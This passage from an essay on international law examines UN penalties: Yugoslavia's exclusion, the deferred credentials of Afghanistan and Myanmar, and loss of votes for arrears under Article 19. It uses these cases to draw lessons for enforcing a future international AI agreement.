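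This case weakens Halberstam's claim that the Charter's list of penalties is complete, because the UN's chief lawyer accepted that a delegation could be barred from taking any part in the Assembly without a suspension. Officially, at least, the members were deciding whether the new federation was the same state as the old one, not punishing it for its conduct. The case therefore doesn't show that the Assembly could do the same to an undisputed member, let alone without the Security Council.

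The arrangement also left Yugoslavia's status unclear for years. Lawyers argued about it in *Correspondents' Agora*, where one complained that the flag outside the UN was the symbol of a state that no longer existed. In 1994, when others questioned whether Yugoslavia was still a party to treaties, its government quoted the Legal Counsel's view that it could still take part in UN organs other than the Assembly (United Nations, 1994).

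Yugoslavia joined as a new member in 2000. Four years later the International Court of Justice held that it had not been a member in 1999, when it sued several NATO countries over their bombing campaign, so the Court could not hear its case. For the eight years its government was outside the Assembly, no one could say for certain whether Yugoslavia was a member. Such doubt would be dangerous in an agreement whose inspections depend on membership.

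### Why the penalty should be in the treaty

If members of an AI agreement improvised a penalty from a rule about delegations, the punished state could argue that they had broken the agreement first. International law sometimes allows a state to suspend its own obligations in response to a serious breach, so the state could present turning away inspectors as lawful. Its allies might retaliate too, as the United States threatened to do for Israel. *On the Degradation of the Constitutional Environment of the United Nations* sympathised with the American position but doubted that withholding dues was lawful, so one disputed penalty could easily have led to a second disputed act.

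An express clause in the treaty would settle whether the penalty exists. A rule of procedure would not be enough, because members cannot use one to give themselves a power that the treaty withholds. For this reason, Halberstam thought the Assembly could not amend rule 27 to authorise exclusion. The treaty could also limit the review of credentials to whether the right official signed them and, where two governments claim one seat, which of them represents the state.

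The United States and China would have their own reasons to want that limit. The American lawyer Louis Sohn suggested in 1964 that members could use a challenge to credentials to get rid of even a permanent member of the Security Council. A great power that feared this might refuse to join, or join and treat every procedural vote as a threat.

Even a clear clause would leave room for disputes about the facts, such as Mexico's claim in 1974 that the arms embargo already met the condition in Article 5. If the drafters gave the great powers a veto over the penalty, the other members would have the same motive the African states had in 1974 to look for a way around the veto.

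## Rival claims to one seat: Afghanistan and Myanmar

When the General Assembly turned South Africa's delegation away in 1974, no one else could take the seat, so the country lost its voice and its vote. Afghanistan and Myanmar have each had two authorities claiming their seat since 2021. Each country still has a diplomat who speaks for it in the Assembly, but he does not answer to the rulers who control the capital. He cannot make those rulers meet the state's obligations, although denying them the seat while the state stays represented may look like a neat way to punish them.

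### Resolution 396 (V)

The Assembly's general guidance on rival claims is resolution 396 (V) of December 1950, which arose from the dispute over China's seat. The Communists had won the mainland in 1949, but the Nationalist government, by then on Taiwan, kept the seat, and UN bodies might have made conflicting decisions about which government represented China. In May 1950 UNESCO, the UN agency for education and culture, asked for general criteria that all UN bodies could apply.

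The UN General Assembly's *Report of the Ad Hoc Political Committee* (1950) records how members tried to write such criteria and gave up. Cuba proposed four tests: effective authority over the territory, the general consent of the population, the ability and will to meet international obligations, and respect for human rights. Britain, which had already recognised China's Communist government, proposed only a test of control: a government had to rule nearly all the territory and be obeyed by most of the population, in a way that seemed permanent. Nationalist China wanted extra conditions that the Communist government could hardly meet, including free elections and no record of helping an aggressor.

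A sub-committee of fourteen states combined these ideas into three factors:

- how far the new authority controls the territory and the population accepts it;
- whether it is willing to carry out the state's obligations under the Charter;
- how far it came to power through processes inside the country.

Egypt moved to delete all three and won by 27 votes to 13, with 14 abstentions. Afghanistan and Burma (now Myanmar) voted for deletion, as did Britain and the Soviet Union. The United States voted against. The deletion left only the vague instruction to consider the Charter's purposes and principles and the circumstances of each case. The Assembly adopted the resolution by 36 to 6, with 9 abstentions, according to its record of the vote.

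In *Recognition by the United Nations of the Representation of a Member State* (1950), the UN General Assembly recommended that other UN bodies take its attitude to a dispute into account. It also declared that this attitude does not by itself affect any member's direct relations with the state concerned. Belgium had persuaded the committee to replace "decision" with the vaguer "attitude".

The deleted factors would probably have led to different results for Afghanistan and Myanmar. The Taliban would do well on control, since they hold nearly all of Afghanistan, but badly on willingness to meet obligations, at least if one counts human rights treaties as well as the Charter. Myanmar's military holds the capital, Naypyidaw, but is fighting a civil war over much of the rest of the country.

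The military also has little popular acceptance. In the November 2020 election, Aung San Suu Kyi's National League for Democracy won 396 of the 476 contested seats, and the military's party won 33. In April 2021, members elected in that vote set up the rival National Unity Government. That government has a much better claim to popular consent, but it doesn't hold the capital or the ministries.

### How the Assembly has used deferral

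The Assembly has no agreed test for choosing between rival governments, so it has decided case by case. *United Nations Credentials Committee* (Gunness and Lilly, 2021) found that effective control mostly decided the disputes before 1990. Cambodia was one exception. From 1979 the Assembly seated the Khmer Rouge as its government, although a Vietnamese invasion had driven them from the capital. Since 1990 the Credentials Committee has sometimes backed elected governments that had lost power. When generals ruled Haiti from 1991 to 1994, the Assembly kept accepting the credentials of the president they had overthrown.

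Gunness and Lilly wrote to influence the committee's first decision on Myanmar after the coup, so they had a reason to stress cases like Haiti's. But their survey also includes contrary evidence from Venezuela, where Nicolás Maduro's government was in control. The Assembly accepted its credentials in 2019 and 2020 despite American objections.

What deferral does to the seat depends largely on who was sitting there when the dispute began, as the cases in the survey show.

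| Case | Who used the seat during the deferral | How the dispute ended |
|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan, 1996–2001 | Envoys of the ousted government | An American-led intervention removed the Taliban |
| Cambodia, 1997–98 | Nobody | The rivals formed a coalition, and the Assembly seated it |
| Guinea, 2009–10 | Envoys already accredited | The opposition candidate won a presidential election |
| Guinea-Bissau, 2012–13 | Envoys already taking part | The transitional government committed itself to elections, and the Assembly accepted its credentials |

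In Cambodia's case the committee deferred its decision "on the understanding" that no one would occupy the seat, so the state itself lost its place for a session, which is much closer to what happened to South Africa. The committee and the Assembly were reluctant to take sides while the two Cambodian parties might still reconcile.

Guinea-Bissau is the most encouraging case for the idea that a government can earn back its seat. The army seized power shortly before the second round of a presidential election, and the authorities that followed promised to hold elections and got the seat within about a year. But the committee had not required this promise when it deferred its decision, and a small country that depends on foreign aid had many other reasons to make it.

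### Afghanistan

The Taliban captured Kabul in late September 1996. Two weeks later, the committee considered credentials from President Burhanuddin Rabbani, whom the Taliban had just driven out. The Taliban had written to object to his diplomats, but the UN's Legal Counsel, Hans Corell, explained that the letters did not count as credentials because they named no new representatives, according to the United Nations' *Credentials Committee Defers Decision on Afghanistan* (1996). The committee therefore had only one set of credentials before it in that first year, but it still deferred its decision at the request of the United States.

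From 1997 the Taliban submitted their own credentials, and each year the Assembly again deferred its decision. Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates recognised the Taliban government, but Rabbani's envoys kept the seat. The Taliban ruled most of the country without it for five years. They lost power because of the invasion that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001, not because they lacked the seat.

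The Taliban took Kabul again in August 2021. That September the committee received one letter from the sitting ambassador and another, six days later, from the foreign ministry, which the Taliban now ran. On 1 December it deferred its decision without a vote, according to the UN Credentials Committee's *Report of the Credentials Committee* (2021). The committee's chair, Anna Karin Eneström of Sweden, would not tell reporters whether the sitting ambassadors still represented Afghanistan and Myanmar, Michelle Nichols of Reuters reported. The Assembly approved the report on 6 December. UN News took this to mean that the ambassadors would stay for the time being (*General Assembly defers decision on Afghanistan and Myanmar seats*, 2021).

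They have stayed ever since, although the ambassador resigned and his colleague Naseer Ahmad Faiq took charge of the mission, according to KabulNow's *UN Postpones Decision to Grant Afghanistan Seat to Taliban for Third Time* (2023). Faiq still held the seat in August 2026, according to Just Security's *A System Working* (2026), an article by the ousted government's ambassador in Geneva. He has been unable to vote since 2024 because Afghanistan is in arrears.

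Russia recognised the Taliban government in July 2025 and was still the only state to have done so a year later. Recognition gave the Taliban an accepted embassy in Moscow and the support of a permanent member of the Security Council, but not the Assembly seat. Resolution 396 (V) keeps a member's bilateral relations separate from the Assembly's view, and in practice this works both ways, so one government's recognition does not bind other members. The committee's November 2025 report again covered both countries. The Assembly adopted it by consensus on 12 December, according to a news release from the Permanent Mission of Myanmar to the United Nations, so Russia evidently did not force a vote. In August 2026 a UN spokesperson said that no member state had moved to transfer the Afghan seat.

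Accounts of the committee's December 2026 meeting focus on Myanmar. The committee has postponed the two cases together every year since 2021, so it very probably postponed Afghanistan's again. This inference from past practice is a little less safe now that Russia has changed its position.

### Myanmar

Myanmar's military seized power on 1 February 2021. On 26 February Kyaw Moe Tun, the UN ambassador appointed by Aung San Suu Kyi's government, asked the Assembly to use "any means necessary" against the military. The military dismissed him the next day. In May it notified the Secretary-General of the dismissal and put forward a former colonel, Aung Thurein, as his replacement.

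The committee has had two letters about Myanmar before it from the start. In August 2021, one came from the military-controlled foreign ministry and the other from Kyaw Moe Tun himself. The UN Credentials Committee's *Report of the Credentials Committee* (2024) lists the same two senders. On a narrow reading of rule 27, a foreign ministry's letter looks stronger than one an ambassador writes about himself. But 106 other members also relied on copies or informal letters that year, many presumably from their own missions, and the committee accepted them all. It gave no reason for treating Myanmar differently except that there were two letters.

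If Kyaw Moe Tun had stayed loyal to the military in February 2021, the committee's deferrals would probably have kept the military's representative in the seat. Because he broke with the military, they have kept the generals out of it for more than five years. An AI agreement could not plan a penalty around something as unpredictable as one diplomat's decision.

Over the winter of 2025–26 Myanmar's military held elections, which its opponents call a sham, and a military-backed government took office. On 13 September 2026 this government said it had revoked the ambassador's status and accused him of illegal activities and misusing mission funds. It was seeking legal action against him through INTERPOL and American agencies, according to AsiaOne's *Myanmar government revokes status and seeks action against UN envoy* (2026). The statement changed nothing at the UN, since the military had already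 dismissed him once and had sent the committee its objections every year.

The committee deferred its decision again on 2 December 2026, according to DVB's *Ambassador Kyaw Moe Tun retains Myanmar's seat at the United Nations* (2026). Radio Free Asia's Burmese service (2026) noted that two of the nine members, China and Russia, support the military's government. The military's main backers therefore acquiesced in the ambassador keeping his seat.

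The Assembly still has to approve a deferral by adopting the committee's report. Burma Campaign UK credited the Assembly with the decision on 3 December, probably prematurely, because news reports describe a decision by the committee. The Assembly usually adopts the report within a few weeks, and it approved the earlier deferrals without a vote or by consensus, so a different outcome this year would be surprising.

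### Whether deferral is a penalty

The excluded rulers have missed out on UN acceptance, which Cyprus Mail described as a step towards the international recognition that both of them wanted. They also have to watch an opponent use their country's name. In March 2022 Kyaw Moe Tun cast Myanmar's vote to condemn Russia's invasion of Ukraine, although the generals in Naypyidaw supported Russia. He also regularly uses the Assembly to accuse the military of war crimes.

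Both governments have protested strongly enough to suggest that they care about being denied their country's seat. In September 2024 Suhail Shaheen, whom the Taliban had named as ambassador, complained that his government had not been invited to the Assembly even though, he said, it had the people's support and ruled the whole country (*Taliban official slams exclusion from UN General Assembly*, bne IntelliNews). Myanmar's government tried to have its former ambassador prosecuted, which suggests the same concern, though it may also want the mission's money and property back.

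But they have kept nearly everything else that a government wants. They collect taxes, run the courts and command the army. Foreign governments talk to them when convenient. The Just Security article criticises about twenty European governments for pressing Brussels to open talks with the Taliban on deportations, without recognising them.

Their conduct at home has not visibly improved either. The Taliban have kept about 2.2 million girls out of secondary school and university. Their law of August 2024 requires women to cover themselves completely in public, and their criminal procedure code of January 2026 punishes criticism of the government. In Myanmar, DVB counted at least 100 deaths in 63 military airstrikes in the two weeks after 19 November 2026. This makes it hard to believe that deferral has had a large effect, though it may have had some, since nobody knows how either government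 would have behaved if it had held the seat.

Deferral lacks the stated breach and the means of ending it that a penalty normally has. The committee's 2021 and 2024 reports contain no finding against the Taliban or Myanmar's military and set no conditions for a change of envoy. DW's *UN defers decision on Myanmar, Afghan Taliban seats* (2022) reported that the committee also deferred on Libya that year, after a rival government claimed the country's seat. That deferral kept the UN-recognised government in Tripoli in the seat and was not generally seen as a punishment, although the committee used the same wording for all three countries.

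Some UN officials have treated the Afghan seat as a reward for good behaviour. In December 2023 Roza Otunbayeva, who headed the UN's mission in Afghanistan, told the Security Council that accepting the treaties Afghanistan had ratified would remain a "non-negotiable condition" for a seat (UN News' *Afghanistan* (2023)). Her condition resembles the second factor that members deleted in 1950. Her statement was a useful signal to the Taliban, but she had no power over credentials, and a government that met her condition could not be sure that the committee would accept its envoy.

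Deferral is better understood as a truce among the other members. China, Russia and the United States disagree about Myanmar, and postponing the decision lets each keep its position without a public defeat, which also explains why deferral lasts. But a truce has a serious weakness for an agreement meant to change a state's behaviour. Nobody can offer the excluded government a deal, because the members have never agreed on what they want from it in return for the seat.

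### Myanmar before the International Court of Justice

Myanmar has legal obligations whether or not the Assembly has decided who represents it. In November 2019 The Gambia sued Myanmar at the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, arguing that Myanmar had broken the Genocide Convention in its treatment of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. About 700,000 Rohingya had fled to Bangladesh after the army's operations in 2017. Aung San Suu Kyi, then the country's civilian leader, led the defence in The Hague that December.

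After the coup, the military took over Myanmar's defence in the genocide case at the International Court of Justice from Aung San Suu Kyi, whom it had imprisoned. Ko Ko Hlaing, a minister in the military's government, led Myanmar's team at the February 2022 hearings on whether the Court had jurisdiction. The National Unity Government had told the Court that it accepted jurisdiction and wanted Kyaw Moe Tun to act for Myanmar, but the Court heard the military's team. Its president, Joan Donoghue, said that the parties to such a case are states, not particular governments. For several years, the military therefore represented Myanmar at the Court while the National Unity Government's side represented it in the General Assembly.

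This fits badly with resolution 396 (V)'s aim of stopping UN bodies from reaching conflicting results. But the resolution recommends only that other bodies take the Assembly's attitude into account. The Assembly had avoided adopting one by deferring its decision, so the Court had none to follow.

Ko Ko Hlaing led the defence again in January 2026, when the Court heard both sides over three weeks, according to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *The Concluding Stage of The Gambia v Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026). On 19 November the Court ruled that Myanmar had committed genocide, the first time it had found that a state had done so. It ordered compensation and safe passage home for the refugees (Agence France-Presse's *Myanmar guilty of genocide against Rohingya, says top UN court* (2026)). Myanmar cannot appeal, as Human Rights Watch's *International Court of Justice Judgment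 in Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026) explained before the ruling. The military-backed government called the judgment unfair and a "great disappointment" (Agence France-Presse's *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling unfair* (2026)).

The case gives limited support to the idea that duties can outlast a loss of rights. A government that the Assembly would not seat sent lawyers to answer for the state for nearly five years. But appearing was in its interest, because it hoped to win and because each appearance let it act as Myanmar's government before a UN body, which the Assembly had not allowed it to do. A government gets no such benefit from admitting inspectors who may find evidence of a violation.

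Myanmar's duty to report on its own conduct is a closer comparison. In January 2020 a panel of 17 judges unanimously ordered Myanmar to protect the Rohingya and to report on its measures within four months (Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Court Orders Myanmar to Protect Rohingya from Genocide* (2020)), and then every six months until the final judgment. Myanmar sent its first report in May 2020, while the elected government was still in office. The Court has not published the reports, so outsiders can't easily check whether the military kept to the timetable after the coup, let alone whether its reports were true. Rohingya groups asked for publication for this reason.

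Compliance with the final ruling will be harder still. The Arakan Army, an ethnic armed group, has controlled most of Rakhine, the Rohingya's home region, since about the end of 2024. Kyaw Moe Tun in New York and the military-backed government in Naypyidaw can each promise that refugees may return safely, though the latter shows little sign of wanting to. Neither could keep that promise in much of Rakhine without the Arakan Army's cooperation.

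### Who can admit an inspector

A government in exile can still carry out some of a state's duties. Afghanistan's mission in Geneva, which never switched allegiance to the Taliban, has submitted reports under the UN women's rights convention and to the Human Rights Council's regular review of every UN member. In the 2024 review, 70 states made 243 recommendations, and the mission promised to report on how Afghanistan was carrying them out. In June 2025 the women's rights committee questioned a delegation of former officials and exiled women leaders. It had also invited the Taliban, who did not reply.

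The mission cannot reopen schools, but these reports provide a record that courts may use later. Outsiders can learn a lot about the treatment of women from exiles and the Taliban's published laws.

An exiled envoy would be of even less use to an AI agreement. He could sign a declaration of the country's data centres, but it would rely on old information, because he wouldn't know how many chips had arrived since he lost contact with his ministries or what anyone was training on them. He could consent to an inspection, but the guards wouldn't take orders from him, so his consent wouldn't get inspectors into the buildings.

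The UN deals with the equivalent problem in Afghanistan by talking to whoever is in control. Its mission in Kabul works with the Taliban as the "de facto authorities", a term chosen to avoid recognising them. In 1999, while Rabbani's envoy still held the seat, the Security Council directly demanded that the Taliban hand over Osama bin Laden. The demand went to the party in control, but the Taliban refused to comply.

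The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear facilities, has also had to consider Myanmar's credentials. In September 2021 its annual conference received credentials signed by the military's foreign minister and submitted through Myanmar's mission in Vienna. The IAEA's *Examination of Delegates' Credentials* (2021) reports that the committee reviewing them discussed "procedural concerns", and the IAEA record for 2022 shows the same concerns again. The mission in Vienna was evidently passing on the military's papers while Myanmar's ambassador in New York was calling for the military's removal. This is awkward for an inspection agency, but the mission can at least get answers from the officials who control the sites.

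An AI agreement could make the same distinction in advance by requiring whoever controls a facility to admit inspectors, and by stating that dealing with those in control does not amount to recognition. The excluded government could still offer access in return for the seat, and members eager to inspect its data centres might accept. That would be a good bargain if the government had seized power but was otherwise keeping to the agreement, and a poor one if it had broken the agreement's central obligations, because it could then regain its rights merely by admitting inspectors it was already obliged to admit.

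## Losing the vote for unpaid dues under Article 19

Afghanistan's envoy, Naseer Ahmad Faiq, still has a seat in the General Assembly but has been without a vote since 2024. Article 19 of the Charter sets a threshold for unpaid dues, and UN staff work out which members have reached it, so the Assembly didn't have to decide anything. Losing the vote for unpaid dues is the only penalty in the Charter that the UN applies routinely. It is also a fairly pure case of partial demotion, since the member loses one right, is still billed, and can look up what it must pay to vote again.

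### How the threshold works

Under Article 19, a member has no vote in the Assembly if its arrears equal or exceed the contributions due from it "for the preceding two full years". These contributions are the compulsory shares that the Assembly assesses for the regular budget, peacekeeping missions and the international criminal tribunals. Voluntary gifts to UN agencies don't count. The UN adds together what a member owes to each of these budgets, so a dollar paid towards any of them reduces its total arrears by the same amount.

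The UN makes the calculation once a year, as of 1 January. It bills members for the regular budget each January and expects payment within 30 days. Only a minority pay on time, according to ISHR, a human rights organisation in Geneva. An unpaid bill counts as arrears from the following 1 January.

Suppose a state's dues were $10 million in one year and $12 million in the next, making its threshold $22 million. If it owes $23 million on 1 January, it loses its vote until it pays just over $1 million. Paying exactly $1 million is not enough, because a state whose arrears equal the threshold still has no vote. The state can go on owing the remaining $22 million or so. The Secretary-General lists each debtor's minimum payment in letters to the Assembly's President.

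A state that wants to pay as little as possible can therefore stay almost two years behind and keep voting. The table shows an example in millions of dollars. The state starts with no debt and has dues of $10 million in the year before year 1.

| Year | Dues for the year | Paid during the year | Owed on the next 1 January | Threshold on that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | 12 | 0.1 | 21.9 | 22 |
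| 3 | 12 | 10 | 23.9 | 24 |
| 4 | 13 | 12 | 24.9 | 25 |

The state pays $100,000 of its first $22 million in bills and never loses its vote. From year 3, it must pay about as much each year as it was billed two years earlier to stay below the threshold. Article 19 therefore limits how late a state can pay but never requires it to clear its backlog.

The annual calculation also lets debtors owe somewhat more before they lose their vote. During year 3, before it pays anything, this state owes $33.9 million, nearly three years' dues, but it can still vote until the next 1 January.

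Until recently the UN credited members in arrears with money they had never paid, because under a 75-year-old rule it returned unspent budget funds to all members. On 30 June 2026 the Assembly agreed to a four-year trial in which the UN will return only funds it holds in cash, according to Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026).

### Causes beyond a state's control

The Assembly may let a member in arrears vote if it fell behind because of "conditions beyond the control of the Member". An expert committee on contributions reviews requests and advises the Assembly. Most of the states that benefit are very poor or have been through a war. In 2021 the Assembly let Comoros, São Tomé and Príncipe, and Somalia vote until the session ended that September, according to Asia-Plus' *Iran loses its voting right in UN General Assembly* (2021).

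Inability to pay is much harder to judge when a state is under sanctions. In January 2021, Iran needed to pay $16,251,298 to get its vote back, according to WTOP's *UN chief says 9 African nations, Iran in arrears on UN dues* (2021). Iran said it had the money but that American sanctions blocked the transfer. It still had no vote in early June. Later that month, after the United States agreed, it paid from funds frozen in South Korea.

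Iran lost its vote again in January 2022, when its minimum payment was about $18 million, and regained it within weeks in the same way. Article 19 makes such repeat losses likely, because a state that pays only the minimum ends up just below the threshold and needs to pay roughly another year's dues before the next 1 January to keep its vote.

Iraq had raised a similar problem in the 1990s, when UN sanctions restricted its oil sales. The UN's account of how the Assembly applied Article 19 in those years includes Iraq's requests. In both cases, other governments' penalties had made it harder for a state to pay its dues. An AI agreement could easily create the same problem if it froze a defecting state's money and also charged it for inspections.

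### The crisis of 1964 and 1965

The hardest test of Article 19 came when the Soviet Union and France refused to pay for peacekeeping. In 1956 the Assembly sent a peacekeeping force to Egypt after the Suez crisis, and in 1960 the Security Council sent a much larger one to the newly independent Congo. The Assembly billed all members for both. The Soviet Union refused to pay for either, because it held that only the Council could authorise such forces and decide who paid. France paid for the force in Egypt but not for the one in the Congo.

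The Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether these costs were "expenses of the Organization", which Article 17 of the Charter requires members to share. In July 1962 the Court said by nine votes to five that they were, in an advisory opinion known as *Certain Expenses*. It reasoned that the Council has primary but not sole responsibility for peace, so the Assembly could organise a force that the host country had accepted. The Assembly endorsed the opinion in December 1962. But advisory opinions don't bind states, and the Soviet Union and France still refused to pay.

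When the General Assembly's regular session opened on 1 December 1964, the Soviet Union and several of its allies had passed the Article 19 threshold. France was due to pass it on 1 January. The United States, which paid about a third of the regular budget, insisted that members this far behind on their dues had no vote. The Soviet Union answered that it owed nothing for operations it considered illegal, and hinted that it might leave the UN if it lost its vote.

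Most members did not want to choose between them, so they avoided voting by agreeing to deal only with matters they could settle without objection. The Assembly admitted Malawi, Malta and Zambia without a vote. Its President, Alex Quaison-Sackey of Ghana, consulted members privately to fill the empty seats on the Security Council, instead of holding the usual election. Most of the Assembly's other work had to wait.

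In February 1965 Albania, which had fallen out with the Soviet Union and was hostile to the United States, tried to force a return to normal business. This led to one vote, in which members overwhelmingly sided with Quaison-Sackey. The United States did not object to the vote because it was only procedural.

The United States gave way on 16 August 1965. Its new ambassador, Arthur Goldberg, said his government still thought its reading of Article 19 was right but accepted that the Assembly would not apply it. He also said there could be "no double standard" and that if other members could refuse to pay for activities they objected to, the United States reserved the right to do the same. On 1 September the Assembly agreed not to raise Article 19 over the Suez and Congo debts and went back to voting as usual.

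This episode is strong evidence against using Article 19 as a model for punishing a great power. No permanent member could veto the penalty, and the UN's highest court had confirmed that the money was owed. The penalty failed because most members preferred giving up their own votes for a session to taking away the Soviet Union's, so the Soviet Union kept both its money and its vote. The United States gained a justification for refusing to pay in future, and it has withheld part of its dues since 1980.

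### Whether the loss is automatic

The crisis arose from a legal dispute about whether the Assembly has to vote before a debtor loses its vote. The Soviet Union argued that it does. Article 18 lists the suspension of "the rights and privileges of membership" among the important questions that need a two-thirds majority, and losing a vote looks like a suspension of rights. The United States argued that the loss follows directly from the debt.

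The American reading fits the text better. Under Articles 5 and 6 a member "may be" suspended or expelled, while under Article 19 a debtor "shall have no vote". The phrase in Article 18 repeats the wording of Article 5, so it most naturally refers to suspension under that article. Article 19 also lets the Assembly permit a debtor to vote, a power it would have little need for if debtors kept their vote until the Assembly took it away.

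Some other treaties require a decision before the penalty applies. Under the 1944 Convention on International Civil Aviation, the Assembly of the UN's civil aviation agency "may suspend" the vote of a member that does not pay within a reasonable time, according to a working paper by the agency (ICAO, 2019).

The UN had begun to treat the loss as automatic before the crisis. In May 1963, Haiti was over the threshold during a special session. The Assembly's President wrote afterwards that he would have announced Haiti's loss of its vote if its delegate had been present for a formal count. The Soviet Union protested, presumably with its own debts in mind. The UN now treats the loss as automatic. Its *Daily Press Briefing by the Office of the Spokesperson for the Secretary-General* for 8 January 2026 records the spokesman, Stéphane Dujarric, telling reporters that the loss is "not a decision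 of the Secretary-General" and would be "triggered automatically".

An automatic rule makes the penalty easier to apply to most states. No one has to propose it, and the debtor's supporters would need a majority to stop it. But someone still has to leave the debtor out when the Assembly counts its votes, and the other members have to accept the result. In 1964 they were not willing to enforce the rule against the Soviet Union.

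### Which states lose their vote

The states that lose their vote today are mostly poor or in political trouble, and many need to pay very little to get it back. The January 2021 list that named Iran also included nine African states. The minimum payment was about $1.4 million for Somalia, but only $81,770 for Zimbabwe and $6,733 for Niger. A government is unlikely to have decided that its vote was worth less than $6,733, so failure to pay such a small sum is more likely to result from disorganisation than defiance.

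Most such states pay fairly soon. The United Nations' *Letter dated 13 January 2025 from the Secretary-General* (2025) lists ten members over the threshold, and its *Letter dated 9 June 2025 from the Secretary-General* (2025) lists four. This suggests that the penalty works well as a reminder. But the Central African Republic, which needed to pay only $29,395 to regain its vote in January 2021, still had no vote five months later.

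The same number of states were over the threshold that September, according to the United Nations' *Letter dated 3 September 2025 from the Secretary-General* (2025). They were very probably the four that ISHR names: Afghanistan, Bolivia, São Tomé and Príncipe, and Venezuela. São Tomé had an exemption, so the other three had no vote. Afghanistan still had no vote in August 2026. Venezuela probably had none either, given the size of its debt, but Bolivia may have paid by then.

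Venezuela shows how hard it can become for a country to regain its vote. According to Fitzgerald, in *Only 14 Countries Have Paid 2018 UN Dues*, Venezuela, Libya and Sudan lost their votes in 2017, and Venezuela and Sudan soon paid enough to recover theirs. Venezuela then fell behind again, and by January 2022 the minimum payment it needed to regain its vote was about $40 million. ISHR puts its debt at nearly 16 years of dues. It would have to pay about 14 years' worth at once to get below the Article 19 threshold.

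Part of the problem is that the Assembly cut Venezuela's share of the budget after its economy collapsed. Smaller bills lower the level of debt at which Venezuela loses its vote, but it still owes the old debt at the old rates. An agreement that copied this formula could make it almost impossible for a state in decline to regain its rights, even if it had started paying again.

In Afghanistan's case, no one has both the money and a reason to pay. The Taliban collect the country's taxes, but paying the UN would restore the vote of a diplomat who opposes them. The diplomat, Faiq, has good reason to want his vote back, but his mission receives no state revenue. The Assembly could reasonably treat the failure to pay as beyond Afghanistan's control, but ISHR's list of exempted states did not include Afghanistan.

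### How little the penalty covers

Article 19 removes a member's vote only in the General Assembly. In January 2023 nine members were over the arrears threshold, according to the United Nations' *Letter dated 17 January 2023 from the Secretary-General* (2023). One of them, Gabon, was then serving a two-year term on the Security Council. It had no vote in the Assembly but could still vote on Council decisions that bind every member of the UN.

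Article 19 of the UN Charter removes a debtor's vote only in the General Assembly, so a permanent member of the Security Council that stopped paying altogether would keep its veto. When a reporter raised this in January 2026, with the United States in mind, UN spokesman Stéphane Dujarric replied that Article 19 "only refers to the General Assembly". The civil aviation convention is stricter, because its members can suspend a debtor's vote in the agency's governing council as well as in its assembly.

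### The United States in 2026

The United States paid nothing towards the UN's regular budget in 2025. It is the largest contributor, assessed at 22 per cent of that budget and 26.15 per cent of peacekeeping costs. Congress has capped the peacekeeping share at 25 per cent since 1994, so part of each peacekeeping bill goes unpaid even when the United States pays up to the cap. Legis1's *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (2026) takes these figures from the Congressional Research Service.

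In *Is the U.S. at risk of losing its vote at the UN?*, a post on his blog casquebleu from the autumn of 2025, the former UN official Eugene Chen put the American debt on 30 September 2025 at $3.883 billion (the post has "million", an obvious misprint). This was just short of the threshold of two years' dues, so the United States would keep its vote in 2026. He expected the debt to pass $5.3 billion during 2026, and the United States would then lose its vote in 2027 unless it paid about $1 billion. He thought such a payment very unlikely, and predicted that the country would lose its vote in 2027 or 2028.

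In February 2026 the United States made its first payment of the year, about $160 million of the $2.196 billion it owed to the regular budget, according to Arab News' *US pays about $160m of the nearly $4 billion it owes* (2026). Shortly before, Secretary-General António Guterres had warned of "imminent financial collapse".

In April the news agency Devex reported that Washington wanted more cost-cutting and measures against China's influence before it would release more money. Dujarric answered that dues are treaty obligations and that members cannot negotiate them or attach conditions to them, according to China Daily's *UN tells US assessed dues are not up for negotiation* (2026).

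The UN's controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, said on 1 July that the regular budget had no cash beyond August.

On 4 August the State Department notified Congress that it planned to pay $725 million towards the regular budget. Reuters reported this on 21 August, and Chen told Reuters that the United States would probably lose its vote in January if it made no further payments, according to KSL's *US plans $725 million payment towards its large UN debt*. ABC News' *US plans to pay $850 million of the $5 billion it owes* (2026) reported that the plan also included $125 million for peacekeeping operations in Haiti and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Some Republicans in Congress objected that the administration was not being tough enough on the UN.

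UN spokesman Farhan Haq said on 16 September that the UN had received the $725 million the day before and another $102 million for peacekeeping the previous Friday. He said the United States still owed $1.312 billion to the regular budget, but the payments had eased the problem with its vote. The Reuters report in Arab News, *US pays $725 million to UN, easing its debt dispute* (2026), describes the payment as ensuring that the United States kept its vote. According to an account of Haq's remarks on the Thai news site RYT9 (2026), he said more specifically that the country was no longer at risk of losing its vote under Article 19 in 2027.

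The American vote was never at risk at the Assembly session opening the following week, because the next calculation was due on 1 January 2027. The news reports nevertheless linked the payment to that session.

The size of the debt over the year was roughly as follows, in billions of dollars.

| Date | Regular budget | Peacekeeping | Total | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | not given separately | not given separately | 3.88 | Chen |
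| May 2026 | 2.04 | 2.2 | 4.28, with tribunals | KSL |
| August 2026 | more than 2 | 3 | about 5 | ABC News |
| 30 September 2026 | 1.31 | 2.95 | 4.26 | Legis1 |

Much of the rise between May and August probably came from new peacekeeping bills, since the peacekeeping budget year begins in July. The United States also disputes the UN's figures and puts its total debt much lower. It has withheld about $153 million on policy grounds, including money for the Human Rights Council and the agency for Palestinian refugees.

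### Why Washington paid

In public, the American government tied payment to reforms it had asked the UN to make, and did not give the threat to its vote as a reason. A State Department official told Reuters that the United States had achieved "historic reforms" at the UN in six months, including nearly $1 billion in cuts, and another official said any payments would depend on further reform, as Hiru News reported.

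The amounts suggest that the vote mattered too. Chen's forecast of a $5.3 billion debt and a payment of about $1 billion implies a threshold of roughly $4.3 billion. The September payments reduced the debt from about $5.1 billion to $4.26 billion. If Chen's estimate was about right, the United States paid close to the minimum needed to keep its vote. But his figures were rounded and a year old. The true threshold was probably a little higher, because otherwise the UN could hardly have declared the risk over with three months of the year left.

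In an earlier case, the United States was about to lose its vote at the end of 1999 over a debt of more than $1 billion. After years of argument, Congress released some of the money, and the government paid enough in December to stay below the threshold. The timing of that payment is hard to explain without Article 19.

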